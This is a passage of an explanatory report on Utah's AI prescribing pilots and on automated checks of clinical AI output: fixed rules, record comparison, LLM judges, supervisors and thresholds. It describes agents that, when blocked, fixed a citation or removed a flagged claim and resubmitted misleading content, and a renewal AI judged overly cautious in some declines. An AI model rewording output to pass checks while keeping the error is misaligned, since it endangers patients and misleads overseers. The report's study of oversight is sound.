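These systems measure something or sort patients, but none prescribes a treatment. Utah has gone further. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily relax state rules for one company to gather evidence on whether the rules should change. The first clinical product it admitted under this arrangement was an AI system from Doctronic that renews prescriptions for chronic conditions.

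The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft" in its title. The system may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it may not start a drug, change a dose or handle controlled substances. The roughly 190 permitted drugs include blood pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and blood thinners.

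The patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software matches the name, reads the drug and dose, and queries Surescripts, a network for prescription data, for anything more recent. If it finds a different dose there, it passes the case to a physician, which is known as escalation. Otherwise it questions the patient about the following:

- what she takes the drug for, and whether it is working
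- side effects and other symptoms
- her other medicines, supplements and allergies
- recent illness, and whether she has had the blood tests that the drug calls for

It then applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or escalates.

Much of this depends on what the patient remembers. Furosemide, a diuretic on the list, can lower potassium. A physician with the chart open could look up the latest level, but Doctronic's software asks the patient whether she has had her tests. The agreement doesn't require access to her health record. In May, several months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addressed whether it should.

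The agreement for Utah's prescription renewal pilot reduces physician review in phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician had to review each decision before the prescription went to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the software would send renewals itself, and physicians would review every one afterwards. After that, they would review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* summarizes a commentary in which Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, counted the early reviews among the pilot's meaningful safeguards.

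Doctronic also has to report how often the AI approves requests, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy. The agreement doesn't set a minimum for any of these, which left the state to decide whether, say, physicians agreeing 90% of the time was enough.

Doctronic's proposal, which is part of the agreement, also includes an LLM judge, a large language model that assesses another model's output, to review every patient conversation. In principle, the judge could take over from the physicians as their review shrinks. But none of the benchmarks measures how many errors it catches. The pilot could therefore end with data on how often physicians agree with the prescribing system but no miss rate for the judge.

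In a letter of 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had heard of the agreement only once the system was live, and asked for its immediate suspension. It argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because someone has to consider whether the dose is still right, whether side effects or interactions have appeared, and whether the drug still works. It warned that a patient who keeps renewing without these checks can stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

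The state refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials replied that the AI asks about all of these things and that a licensed physician was still approving every renewal before it went out. The physician's review was a good reason not to suspend the pilot in April, but it doesn't address the board's concern about the later phases, when renewals would go out without a physician's prior approval.

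The board's point about the purpose of renewals is reasonable, but in its letter it compares the AI with a physician who reassesses the patient each time. Doctronic contends in its proposal that clinicians often renew prescriptions without any patient contact. If so, the AI's long questionnaire may be more thorough than the process it replaces. Measuring how many unsuitable renewals clinicians approve in ordinary practice could settle the dispute, but neither side did this in the exchange.

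Utah has tightened the pilot's terms. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications must now reach 250 prescriptions before it can move to the second phase, whereas the earlier threshold was 250 prescriptions in total. The office must still approve the move. Uneventful antihistamine renewals should therefore no longer help riskier drugs qualify for the second phase.

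The office also removed butalbital and flecainide from the list. Butalbital is a barbiturate in some headache tablets and can cause dependence. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms but can cause dangerous ones, especially in people with damaged hearts. The presence of either drug on a list for routine renewal suggests that the medical review before the launch was not strict enough.

### What Doctronic's first results show

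In May 2026, Doctronic published results for the first five months of its Utah pilot, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports the main figures. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the others, the physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two accepted the renewal 97% of the time. The AI declined to renew in the remaining 28%, and physicians thought it was right in 69% of these cases and overly cautious in 31%.

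For every 1,000 requests, this works out as follows.

| AI's recommendation | Requests | Physicians' view |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | 655 | First physician agreed |
| Renew | 43 | First physician wanted more information, second accepted |
| Renew | 22 | Neither physician accepted |
| Do not renew | 193 | Physician agreed |
| Do not renew | 87 | Physician thought it overly cautious |

The 22 renewals are the most worrying, because the software would have sent them to a pharmacy if it had been working alone. They are not necessarily errors, since a physician who wants more information may find that the renewal was fine. The 43 cases are also hard to classify. If one careful physician sees a problem and another doesn't, the second may have missed it, so counting every such case as a success for the AI gives the most favorable figure possible.

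The 87 overly cautious decisions are false alarms that take up physicians' time. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can tune the system to approve more requests. That would approve some of the 87, but it may also approve some of the 193 requests that the AI was right to hold back.

Doctronic's own physicians reviewed only a small sample, and the state has started an independent review. Doctronic also produced the earlier evidence, which concerned a different task. In 500 urgent-care consultations, its AI and the clinician gave the same leading diagnosis in 81% of cases and compatible treatment plans in 99.2%. Success at choosing treatments for new complaints is weak evidence that the AI can spot the one patient in fifty whose long-standing tablets have become dangerous.

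About three months after the launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* page reported no serious incidents. Doctronic had rated its own disagreements with physicians as carrying minor-to-moderate risk at most. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could exploit deliberately, though the office thought harm to typical users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit.

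All of this comes from a period when physicians approved every prescription first. The pilot was still in that phase after seven months, so nobody had yet seen how the AI performed on its own, and the absence of serious incidents reflects the physicians' review as well as the AI's output.

### Nolla's acne prescriptions

Nolla Health, a New York company, began offering AI-written acne prescriptions to patients in Utah on 5 October 2026. These are first prescriptions, so the software also makes the diagnosis. A patient photographs her face and answers questions about her health. The software then scores the severity of her acne, chooses a treatment and prepares the prescription.

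The company chose an area where mistakes are unlikely to do much damage. HealthDay (2026) reports that the pilot covers eight medicines applied to the skin, whose most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy restricts it to adults with mild to moderate acne. Fixed rules, which the office calls hard stops, block or escalate patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, have severe acne, or have a condition that makes the drug unsafe. The software can't prescribe tablets, including isotretinoin, an effective acne drug that causes severe birth defects.

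For the first 100 patients, the state's terms require two independent Utah-licensed physicians to approve each prescription before it goes to the pharmacy, though press reports tend to mention only one. For the next 400 patients, the software sends the prescriptions and physicians review them weekly. After that, physicians check at least 10% each month, along with every case involving an adverse event or a disagreement. A serious adverse event or system failure at any stage returns all prescriptions to prior review.

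Unlike Doctronic's original agreement, these terms include a pass mark. Prior review can end only if, "across hundreds of cases", the physicians agreed with the AI at least 95% of the time and the software missed no hard stops. One hundred patients would provide that many cases only if most of them received several prescriptions, so the first stage may have to last longer than the press reports suggest.

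The licensing board had more influence this time. Nolla met with the board before the approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews. The state has waived its requirement for a licensed prescriber, although a clinician's name still appears on each prescription.

The performance figures so far predate the launch. Nolla's chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, told KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company had tested over 10,000 cases. NDTV Profit's *AI Is Now Writing Prescriptions For Acne In This US State* gives Nolla's own figure of more than 96% agreement with doctors. That is only just above the pass mark, and without details of the cases it is impossible to tell whether the disagreements were differences in preference or mistakes.

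Utah is adding more pilots like this. August AI will renew prescriptions from an initial list of about 148 drugs, according to FOX 13's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*, and Legion Health's pilot covers psychiatric maintenance drugs. In a third pilot, software from Expect Fitness drafts pelvic floor exercise plans, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). All three begin with clinicians reviewing the output before it is used.

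### How the pilots compare with the older systems

The older systems have a narrow output. The laboratory's software releases a result or holds it, and the retinopathy software refers a patient or tells her to come back in a year. Nolla's system is also fairly narrow, treating one condition by choosing from eight creams and gels, although it has to diagnose the condition too. Doctronic's system can only renew a prescription or escalate, but it is in effect performing about 190 related tasks, because renewing a blood thinner depends on different facts from renewing an antihistamine. Testing it by medication group is therefore sensible.

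All of the systems have a defined way to get a case to a person, and the pilots' ways are arguably better than those of the older systems. A woman whose cervical slide the software has filed as normal can't ask for a person to read it, because she doesn't know that nobody has. Doctronic's patients can ask for a physician at any point, and pharmacists can send back any renewal. But automatic escalation still depends on the software detecting that a case is difficult, and a patient who has forgotten to mention a new drug has no reason to ask for help.

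The pilots' most serious weakness is that they have no reference standard. The retinopathy trial used specialist graders who worked from better images and didn't know the software's answer. MAVARIC used tissue samples, and MASAI tracked which women later developed cancer. Utah instead measures whether physicians agree with the AI. Doctronic's physician reviewers judged renewals from information the AI had gathered, so if it failed to ask about a symptom, they may not have known that anything was missing.

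Agreement can be high even if the AI makes many mistakes, because reviewers miss some of them. Suppose 12% of an AI's prescriptions are wrong, and the reviewing physicians overlook 60% of the wrong ones and never object to a correct one. They will object to 4.8% of prescriptions and agree with the other 95.2%, which is enough to pass Nolla's 95% mark. A second physician helps only if she doesn't overlook the same things. It would be much better to compare the AI's prescriptions with those that physicians write for the same patients without seeing the AI's choice. Physicians could do this during the phase when they have to review every case anyway.

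The checks that follow the software's output also matter. A physician reads the laboratory's potassium result before treating anyone, and can repeat the test if the number doesn't fit the patient. Screening tests are repeated, so a later test can find some of what an earlier one missed. In the prescribing pilots, the software's decision sends a drug to the patient, and a pharmacist is the only professional who sees it first. That is probably acceptable for an acne cream, but doing the same for a blood thinner, even with a limit of 90 days, goes further than any of the older uses of software.

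Spot checks won't make up for this. If Doctronic's system approved 10,000 renewals, and 3% were ones that neither physician would have accepted, as in the first results, 300 would be doubtful. A 10% monthly sample would include about 30 of those, some time after the patients had started taking the tablets. The other 270 would be found only if the automated judge, a pharmacist or the patient noticed something wrong.

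## How does an automated check of AI output work?

An automated check compares an AI system's output with something else, such as a written rule, the patient's record, another model's judgment, or the cases developers used to test the system. The errors it can find depend on that comparison. A rule about doses can catch a tenfold overdose, but it can't detect that a summary gives the wrong reason for an operation, so developers usually combine several methods.

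### Fixed rules

Rules work best on structured output, which has separate fields for the patient, drug, dose, unit and route. For the potassium order, software could check that:

- the patient on the order is the one whose chart the AI opened
- the record has a potassium result from the past 24 hours, and the AI looked it up before ordering
- the result is low enough to need treatment
- recalculating the dose from the result gives the same number, and the unit is mEq

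These checks would stop several of the kinds of error that Ghafouri planted.

Rules can also check citations. *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) presents 11 rules for AI agents that prepare documents in a simulated radiology department. Every clinical statement must cite a source. The source must exist in the version cited, belong to the same patient and examination, and be the latest version unless the agent marks the statement as historical. An agent can record that someone told the referring physician about a finding only if the system has a record of that conversation.

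Another rule rejects any claim about the status of a report or task if nobody has written a check for that kind of claim. This cautious approach, known as default deny, also blocks correct claims that the developers didn't anticipate. It caused about half of the rules' unnecessary blocks in the study.

A fixed rule gives the same answer for the same input, and a pharmacist can read it and disagree with it. But rules cover only what someone thought to write down. The four checks above would pass 30 mEq of potassium for a patient with kidney failure, who can't clear it normally, unless the hospital added a rule about kidney function. Similarly, a rule can confirm that a cited source exists without checking whether it supports the statement.

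### Comparison with the patient's record

Most clinical writing has no dose field to test. A discharge summary might contain 30 separate claims in one paragraph, and checking them means finding the relevant passages among hundreds of notes. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, describe a system from Stanford that does this in four steps:

1. A language model splits the summary into single claims, such as "the patient had a history of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease".
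2. The same process turns the notes in the patient's record into a searchable collection of facts, each with its date and the type of author.
3. For each claim, the software retrieves up to 50 of the most relevant facts, searching by both meaning and wording.
4. A language model compares the claim with those facts, labels it and gives a reason.

Each claim gets the label "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed". *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2026) uses "not supported" for claims that the patient's record contradicts or only partly supports, and "not addressed" for claims that the record doesn't mention. A "not addressed" claim may be invented, or it may be something the patient told the physician that morning.

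In one example, an AI-written summary stated that a 77-year-old man was intubated because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the team had intubated him for a procedure and removed the tube shortly afterwards. VeriFact labelled the claim "not supported" and gave this discrepancy as the reason. A tired reader could easily miss the error because the man had been intubated and only the explanation was wrong.

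To test the system, Chung and colleagues took hospital summaries for 100 patients, some written by clinicians and some by a language model, and divided them into 13,290 sentences and single claims. Three clinicians labelled each one, and the majority label became the reference standard. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or almost two and a half minutes per label. At that pace, one person would need over an hour to check a paragraph with 30 claims, though a hospital's own record system might be quicker to search than the PDF copies of the notes that the clinicians used.

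On the AI-written summaries, VeriFact agreed with the reference standard on 92.7% of sentences and 88.8% of individual claims. The version later published in *NEJM AI* reports up to 93.2% agreement, according to HLTH's *Stanford’s VeriFact Uses AI To Verify LLM-Generated Clinical Records* (2026). Chung and colleagues compare the 92.7% with the highest agreement among clinicians, 88.5%, and suggest that VeriFact is better than the average clinician at this task.

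That comparison is too favourable to the software. The 88.5% is for single claims, and VeriFact scored 88.8% on those. It is also harder to agree with another individual than with a majority, because an individual is more likely to be mistaken. If two clinicians each choose the right label 94% of the time and make mistakes independently, they will agree only about 88.5% of the time. VeriFact may be about as good as an individual clinician, but these figures don't show that it is better.

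Clinicians also agreed much less often on possible errors. Among claims in AI-written summaries that at least one clinician had labelled "not supported", they agreed only 34% of the time. The figure is bound to be somewhat low because this group excludes every claim they unanimously accepted, but it still suggests that the reference standard is least reliable for the errors a checker is meant to catch.

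The splitting step can introduce errors. One summary listed several tests, including a heart ultrasound, and then several conditions that the tests had ruled out. The language model turned this into the claim that the heart ultrasound showed no infection around the eyes, but a heart ultrasound can't detect that.

VeriFact also treats the record as true and can't detect omissions, since it checks only the claims in a summary. Its agreement with clinicians fell to about 79% on summaries written by people, even with the two negative labels merged into one. The people who wrote those summaries had drawn on conversations and notes that weren't in the record available to the software. Agreement could also fall if a physician edits an AI draft to add what she has just learned from the patient.

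### A language model as judge

VeriFact prompts a language model with a narrow question about one claim at a time. An LLM judge can also assess a whole document against written criteria. *Artificial Authority*, a review of LLM judges in healthcare, describes a test in which Croxford and colleagues had a model score summaries of patient records on nine qualities, including accuracy, thoroughness and organization. The model's scores agreed closely with clinicians' scores (an intraclass correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement). The model took 22 seconds per summary, while the physicians took about ten minutes.

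However, a quality score is not much use for finding a particular error. A summary with one wrong dose can still be thorough and well organized, and may deserve a high score on most of the nine qualities. A judge that decides whether an action may go ahead needs more specific questions.

The LLM checker that Eminovic and colleagues used is a good example. It receives the proposed action, every document the agent could have opened, the agent's earlier documents and requests, and the written policy for the task. It then assesses whether:

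- the sources support the statement's certainty, so that a "possible" finding has not become a definite one
- the statement has the right polarity, meaning that it doesn't affirm something the source denies
- the timing is right, for example that a "new" finding was not already there last year
- any of the sources contradict each other
- the finished document leaves out anything important

Fixed rules can't do this because it requires reading the text. A judge can also read the log of an agent's actions and detect a skipped lab test, even if no rule covers it.

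But a judge is less predictable than a rule. When the researchers ran their checker three times on 20 correct sequences of actions, it passed 16 or 17 each time, and the ones it blocked varied between runs. Another model they considered passed only eight of the 20 and took about 25 minutes per case, which would be too slow for most uses on a ward. A judge can also fail to return an answer. This system then blocks the action, so a crash can't let an error through.

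### Several models or repeated runs

Software can reduce random variation in a judge's verdicts by running the same judge several times. It can instead use several different models as judges, which can also catch mistakes peculiar to one of them.

*Enhancing the quality and trustworthiness of large language model-generated summaries* tested a panel of five models that checked claims in summaries of cancer research. The panel's verdicts best matched those of human experts when it accepted a claim only if four of the five models did. Adding models to the panel reduced the share of claims that it accepted but the experts considered invented.

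Panels of models can also check for omissions if someone first specifies what a document should contain. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief*, clinicians list the key facts for a patient's discharge summary, and several models vote on whether each fact is there. The vote agreed with a panel of seven physicians at a kappa of 81%, compared with 67% for a single expert. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 100% is perfect.) But a clinician has to know the patient well enough to write the list, which takes some of the time the check was supposed to save. This method is therefore more practical for testing a system on a sample of patients than for checking every summary.

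Software can also run the generator several times and compare the results. If nine runs produce an order for 30 mEq and one produces 300, at least one of them is wrong. This check can be used even where there is no rule or record to compare with, but it finds only errors that vary between runs. Comparing different models also misses any mistake they share.

### Unusual inputs

A system that has been reliable for adults with normal kidney function may not be reliable for a child or a patient on dialysis. Developers can therefore have software compare each new case with the cases they tested the system on, which is called out-of-distribution detection. The software may run a simple check, such as whether the patient's age is within the tested range. It may also make a statistical comparison by representing each case as a list of numbers and measuring how far the new case is from the tested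 ones.

If a case is too unusual, the system can abstain (give no answer) or escalate the case to a person. The retinopathy software abstains when the photographs are too poor. A hospital using VeriFact could escalate summaries for new patients with almost no records, because VeriFact would label many true statements "not addressed".

This method identifies cases in which there is little evidence that the system works, rather than errors themselves, so most of the answers it holds back may be correct. It will also miss errors in cases that look ordinary, such as swapped tubes from two patients with normal potassium. Abstention is safe only if someone is available to take over, because a patient with dangerously low potassium at three in the morning still needs treatment if the software doesn't order it.

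### Between the proposal and the action

Checks prevent harm only if they run before an action takes effect. In the system built by Eminovic and colleagues, an agent can read records freely, but anything it tries to write, send or mark as complete must pass the checks first.

The checks run roughly in order of how much computation they need, starting with the least. Basic software controls confirm that the patient exists, that the agent has permission to act, and that the fields are in the right format. The 11 rules come next, and the LLM checker then reviews whatever the rules have passed. If a check blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can revise the action twice. The agent can take at most 40 steps in the whole task.

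In one of the simulated cases, a CT scan to follow up a patient's known aneurysm unexpectedly showed a large blood clot in the arteries of the lungs, with signs of strain on the heart. Nothing in the record showed that anyone had told the referring physician about the clot. The record also contained a chest X-ray report from the day before, which described fluid around the lung and noted that those findings had been communicated by telephone.

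The agent, the language model GLM-5.3, had to write an overview of what the CT scan had found and who knew about it. After nine steps of reading, it tried to save a draft. The draft correctly listed the clot as not communicated, but listed the fluid as "communicated in person" and cited the X-ray report. A physician who read it could have concluded that someone had already passed on the CT results, although nobody had mentioned the clot.

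A rule compared the examination covered by the draft overview with the one the cited report came from, and blocked the draft because they didn't match. The agent then removed the statement, filed an urgent request for someone to tell the referring physician about the clot, and reported the task as complete. The rule didn't need medical knowledge or a way to tell that the X-ray report was misleading.

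The researchers chose this episode because the checks worked well in it, but across the whole study, about two-thirds of blocks stopped actions that were fine. The rules and the LLM checker together reduced serious errors by about a third.

In another case, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5.5 tried to record the follow-up of a growing lung nodule as completed, although the latest report recommended a biopsy. A rule and the LLM checker blocked the first attempt, because the agent had cited an examination for the wrong statement and quoted a passage that wasn't in the source. Only the LLM checker blocked the second attempt, because "completed" contradicted the recommendation for a biopsy, and the third attempt passed.

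The second attempt is a reason to be careful about sending feedback to the generator, because an agent can fix the citation that broke a rule and leave the medical mistake in place. With unlimited attempts, it might find a wording that passes every check, so it is sensible to limit revisions. In a hospital, a case that reaches the limit should go to a person.

### Setting the threshold

A fixed rule either passes an output or blocks it. An AI judge, a panel of judges or a test for unusual inputs can instead produce a score, such as the share of 16 runs in which a judge rejected the output. Someone has to choose the score at which the system rejects an output. A stricter threshold catches more errors but also raises more false alarms.

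Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, propose a way to make this choice. They set a limit on the share of correct outputs that the checker may reject, and then look for the checker and threshold that reject the most wrong ones:

minimize the miss rate, subject to: false alarm rate ≤ chosen limit

(The paper calls a rejected correct output a false negative, whereas here it is a false alarm.)

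They developed this for mathematics, where an AI system may produce many attempted proofs of which few are right. The checker discards the attempts it rejects, and an expert reads the rest. Rejecting a correct proof could lose a discovery, so the limit on false alarms comes first. If p is the share of attempts that are correct, the expert's workload is:

attempts read per correct proof = 1 + [(1 − p) × miss rate] ÷ [p × (1 − false alarm rate)]

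Suppose 5% of attempts are correct. Without a checker, the expert reads 20 attempts for every correct one. Repeated voting by one model rejected 38.4% of wrong solutions to problems from the Putnam competition for university students, with false alarms (correct solutions rejected) limited to 5%. At that rate, the expert would read about 13 attempts per correct one. The researchers' method, OSVerify, rejected 70.4% with the same model, which would reduce the number to about seven.

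OSVerify separates finding a possible error from judging whether it matters. One component reads the solution as a whole, then in halves and quarters, and lists everything that might be wrong. Another classifies each suspected error 16 times as imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. The final score is the highest share of "serious" verdicts that any one suspected error received. The first component can therefore list even doubtful errors without causing every solution with a small slip to be rejected. A similar split might suit clinical notes, where a checker should distinguish a wrong dose from a misspelled name, but Nie and colleagues tested OSVerify only on mathematics.

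Very strict limits on false alarms can make a checker useless. On the same Putnam problems, OSVerify could reject nothing when the limit was zero, because a single correct solution with a very high score can push the threshold above the scores of all the incorrect ones. With extra training for the component that judges suspected errors, it rejected 85.8% at the same limit. The researchers chose their thresholds using the same solutions on which they reported results. A hospital would have to set its threshold on past cases and then confirm that it still worked on other cases.

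A stricter checker saves the mathematician time because it passes less for her to read, but it gives a hospital physician more work under delegated search, where she investigates what the checker flags.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 potassium orders are wrong, and a judge reads each order 16 times. With made-up but plausible error rates, the choice might look like this.

| Votes needed to flag an order | Wrong orders missed | Correct orders flagged | Total warnings |
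|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 16 | 20 | 1,330 | 1,810 |
| 8 of 16 | 50 | 285 | 735 |
| 16 of 16 | 145 | 95 | 450 |

If the hospital allows false alarms on up to 5% of correct orders, it should set the threshold at 8 of 16 votes. If it allows only 1%, it has to require all 16 votes, and almost three times as many errors get through. Lowering the threshold from 8 votes to 1 catches 30 more errors but adds 1,075 warnings, or about 36 for each extra error caught. The extra warnings may be worthwhile for tenfold overdoses but not for mislabelled fields, so the hospital could use different thresholds for different kinds of error.

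For the most dangerous errors, it would make more sense to reverse the formulation and limit the miss rate first, then minimize false alarms. A missed error here could let an overdose reach a patient, which is more serious than losing a discovery, the worst outcome in mathematics.

How much a false alarm matters also depends on where the flagged order goes next. If it goes back to the generator first, as in the radiology system, many false alarms will take only a few seconds of computing, and the physician will never see them. The hospital can then use a stricter threshold, although a generator that has to revise a correct order may replace it with a wrong one.

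### ADVOCATE, a full design for heart failure

ARPA-H, the US government's research agency for health, is funding an attempt to combine most of these methods in one system. Its $62.7 million ADVOCATE programme aims to produce AI agents that manage heart failure between visits to a clinician, and a separate AI system that supervises them.

Heart failure is a plausible place to try this because the treatment is well established but laborious. According to Atman Health (2026), one of the companies in the programme, patients need four classes of drug, and clinicians must raise the doses over months while checking blood pressure, kidney function and other blood tests. In major patient registries, only about 1% of eligible patients were on target doses of at least three of the four. A wrong adjustment can cause kidney injury or a dangerous rise in potassium.

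Three companies are building agents that talk to patients. Tempus AI is adding continuous monitoring to its patient app, and does a deeper analysis when a patient's condition changes. The other two rely heavily on fixed rules, but in different places.

Updoc's conversational AI proposes an action, and a rules system built by clinicians checks the proposal against approved protocols before anything happens. For example, the AI might propose a higher dose of spironolactone, a heart failure drug that raises potassium. If the protocol requires a recent potassium result below a certain level, the rules would block the increase for a patient whose last test was three months ago.

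In Atman, a language model handles the conversation and interprets the records, and a separate rule-based engine with more than 9,000 clinical criteria chooses the treatment. This should prevent the language model from making up a dose. But the engine depends on the model's interpretation, so if the model misinterprets a patient's mention of dizziness, the engine can choose the wrong treatment even when its rules are correct.

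Stanford University is building the supervisor, which has three stages, each using more computing than the last. It filters for outliers, screens with rules, and then runs what ARPA-H describes as a "deep-research auditing agent", which gives a reason for its verdict on each claim. ARPA-H's announcement doesn't specify which cases reach the agent. If it audits only cases flagged by the earlier stages, it would miss any mistake that looks ordinary and breaks no rule.

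Under ARPA-H's *Innovative Solutions Opening for Agentic AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Care Transformation (ADVOCATE)* (2026), which invited proposals, the supervisor would decide whether each action can safely proceed or should go to a clinician, and would switch the agent into a safe mode if its reasoning deteriorates. The document's stated aim is to move beyond having clinicians approve AI output before it affects treatment. Actions the supervisor approved would therefore take effect without a physician's decision, which goes further than delegated search. However, health systems are supposed to require a clinician's approval in high-risk situations.

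ARPA-H has hired the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory to evaluate the systems independently. Under the plan in the January document, one evaluation starts after nine months, with simulated patients, and another after 21 months, with human users. The agents must perform about as well as cardiologists and keep their serious error rate below 5% in the first year and below 3% in the second.

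A serious error rate of 3% would be far too high for an agent working alone, so patient safety depends heavily on the supervisor. If that rate applies to each action and the supervisor misses 10% of serious errors, 30 serious errors would still reach patients in every 10,000 actions.

The companies must apply for FDA authorization within 24 months of the contract award. ARPA-H announced the awards in September 2026, so the deadline should fall around September 2028. Stanford is to seek a different kind of FDA approval for its supervisor, as a tool for evaluating other medical devices. Large randomized trials are planned for the last 15 months of the 39-month programme, to compare the agents with usual care at Kaiser Permanente and at health systems working with Duke University. The applications are therefore due before the trials have produced any results.

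## How many clinical errors do automated checks catch?

The best measurements of automated checks come from simulated hospital records, where researchers can score every action against a known right answer. Rules and LLM judges together caught 97% of errors in one study from late 2026, but a similar combination reduced serious errors by only about a third in another study from the same period.

### Planted errors

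In Ghafouri's test of planted errors, six open-weight language models judged 193 correct runs and 416 faulty copies separately.

Ghafouri scored the judges by paired discrimination, which measures how much more often a judge flags the faulty copy than the correct run it came from:

paired discrimination = share of faulty copies flagged − share of matching correct runs flagged

A judge's score equals 1 minus its miss rate minus its false alarm rate. A judge that flags 90 of 100 faulty copies and 20 of the 100 correct originals scores 0.70, while one that flags everything or flags at random scores zero. Two judges can have the same score even if one mostly misses errors and the other mostly raises false alarms.

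Ghafouri varied how much of each run the judges could see. When they saw only the task and the agent's final answer, they scored about zero and flagged 56% of the correct runs. They could not have detected errors that leave the final answer unchanged, such as a skipped potassium test. But they did no better when the error changed the answer, because they had nothing to compare it with.

Adding the agent's actions, such as the order it placed, raised the score to almost 0.5 for errors that left the answer unchanged, but the judges still flagged about 40% of the correct runs. Adding the record's responses, such as the potassium result itself, raised the score to 0.81 and cut false alarms to 7%. Access to the record affected the score much more than the wording of the judges' instructions, which changed it by at most 0.10.

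Showing the judges the agent's reasoning as well didn't help overall, and it made them worse at spotting values the agent had misreported. This may be because a judge accepts a wrong number more readily when it comes with a plausible explanation, but the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

Extra medical training didn't help either. MedGemma, the only medically trained judge, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses even with the full record of each run, while the other five judges missed none.

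### Rules and judges together

Ghafouri also tested a set of fixed rules that checked the patient's identity, the required lab tests, the dose, the values the agent reported, and whether the agent had placed the orders it said it had placed. The rules caught 71% of the planted errors and a majority of the judges caught 87%, but the rules and the judges missed different kinds of errors.

| Planted error | Cases | Rules caught | Majority of judges caught |
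|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 100% | 100% |
| Dose ten times too large or too small | 18 | 100% | 100% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | 30% | 100% |
| Lab result ignored | 60 | 100% | 85% |
| Required lab test skipped | 38 | 100% | 95% |
| Value misreported | 60 | 70% | 35% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | 100% | 90% |
| Wrong code for a test, drug or referral | 60 | 0% | 100% |

The rules missed every wrong code because none of them covered codes, but the judges caught them all. The rules caught every skipped lab test that the judges missed. Together they caught 97% of the errors (95% confidence interval 95% to 98%).

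The other 3% is about a dozen errors. They must all be misreported values, since for every other type either the rules or the judges caught every case. So the rules and judges together missed about one in five misreported values. Ghafouri reviewed 40 cases in which a judge had called a run safe, and in nine of them the judge's explanation mentioned that the reported value contradicted the record.

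The overall figure therefore depends on the mix of errors Ghafouri chose. If an agent's only mistakes were misreported values, the same checks would catch about 80% of them.

The 97% also has no matching false alarm rate. Ghafouri accepted a run as correct only if it passed the rules, so the rules could not raise a false alarm on any correct run. On a real ward they would raise some, in addition to the judges' false alarms.

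The cases were also simpler than most clinical work, since each run was short and contained a single error. Agents produced few suitable medication orders, so 32 of the 34 correct ones came from scripts. The severity ratings came from predefined rules that no clinician had reviewed. Only 12 of the 416 errors had the highest rating, which is too few to estimate how often the checks would miss an error that could kill someone.

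### Errors that agents make by themselves

Eminovic and colleagues gave six AI agents tasks in the simulated radiology department and counted the errors that took effect. They didn't plant any errors in the agents' work.

The test used 48 scenarios. Forty-three of them also had a second version, in which one outside document contained a plausible but misleading statement. For example, one transfer letter put a collapsed lung on the wrong side. Each agent attempted all 91 versions under three arrangements, for a total of 1,638 attempts: with basic access controls only, with the 11 rules added, and with both the rules and an LLM checker.

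Three radiologists agreed on the right answers in advance, and a program that used no language model scored the agents' statements against those answers. The main outcome was the share of attempts with at least one high-severity error, meaning one that could immediately affect the patient's care.

| Arrangement | All attempts | Without a misleading document | With a misleading document |
|---|---|---|---|
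| Access controls only | 19.4% | 14.9% | 25.0% |
| Rules added | 16.7% | 11.5% | 21.6% |
| Rules and LLM checker | 13.2% | 8.3% | 17.4% |

The rules and the LLM checker together reduced the rate of serious errors by 6.2 percentage points (95% confidence interval 3.0 to 9.5), or about a third. The effect of the rules alone was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

Misleading documents explain many of the remaining errors. Agents opened the misleading document in 83% of the attempts that contained one, and did so equally often whether or not they went on to make a serious error. They cited that document as the source for 58% of their seriously wrong statements, so in most cases they had seen the false information and accepted it. A letter that names the wrong lung can still pass all of the rules about sources if it cites a document that contains the same error.

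Serious errors did not fall when the researchers replaced the checker, the fairly small Gemma-4-31B, with the larger and more capable Claude Sonnet 5.5 for two of the agents. The estimate was a rise of 2.1 points, with an interval from a fall of 4.3 to a rise of 8.4. Sonnet blocked about half as many actions as Gemma, and a similar share of its blocks were justified. The researchers think the remaining errors are hard to catch because the false statements look well supported. That is plausible, but with only one run for each of two agents, the test could have missed a modest benefit.

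The checks correctly blocked something in 170 attempts, but 41 of these still ended with a serious error. In some of those 41, the agent removed the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the misleading content.

With both layers running, the checks blocked 595 actions, and 404 of those blocks were unnecessary. The 6.2-point fall amounts to about 34 fewer attempts with a serious error, so the checks made roughly 12 unnecessary blocks for each such attempt avoided. The agents completed just as many tasks correctly, because they could revise a blocked action and try again.

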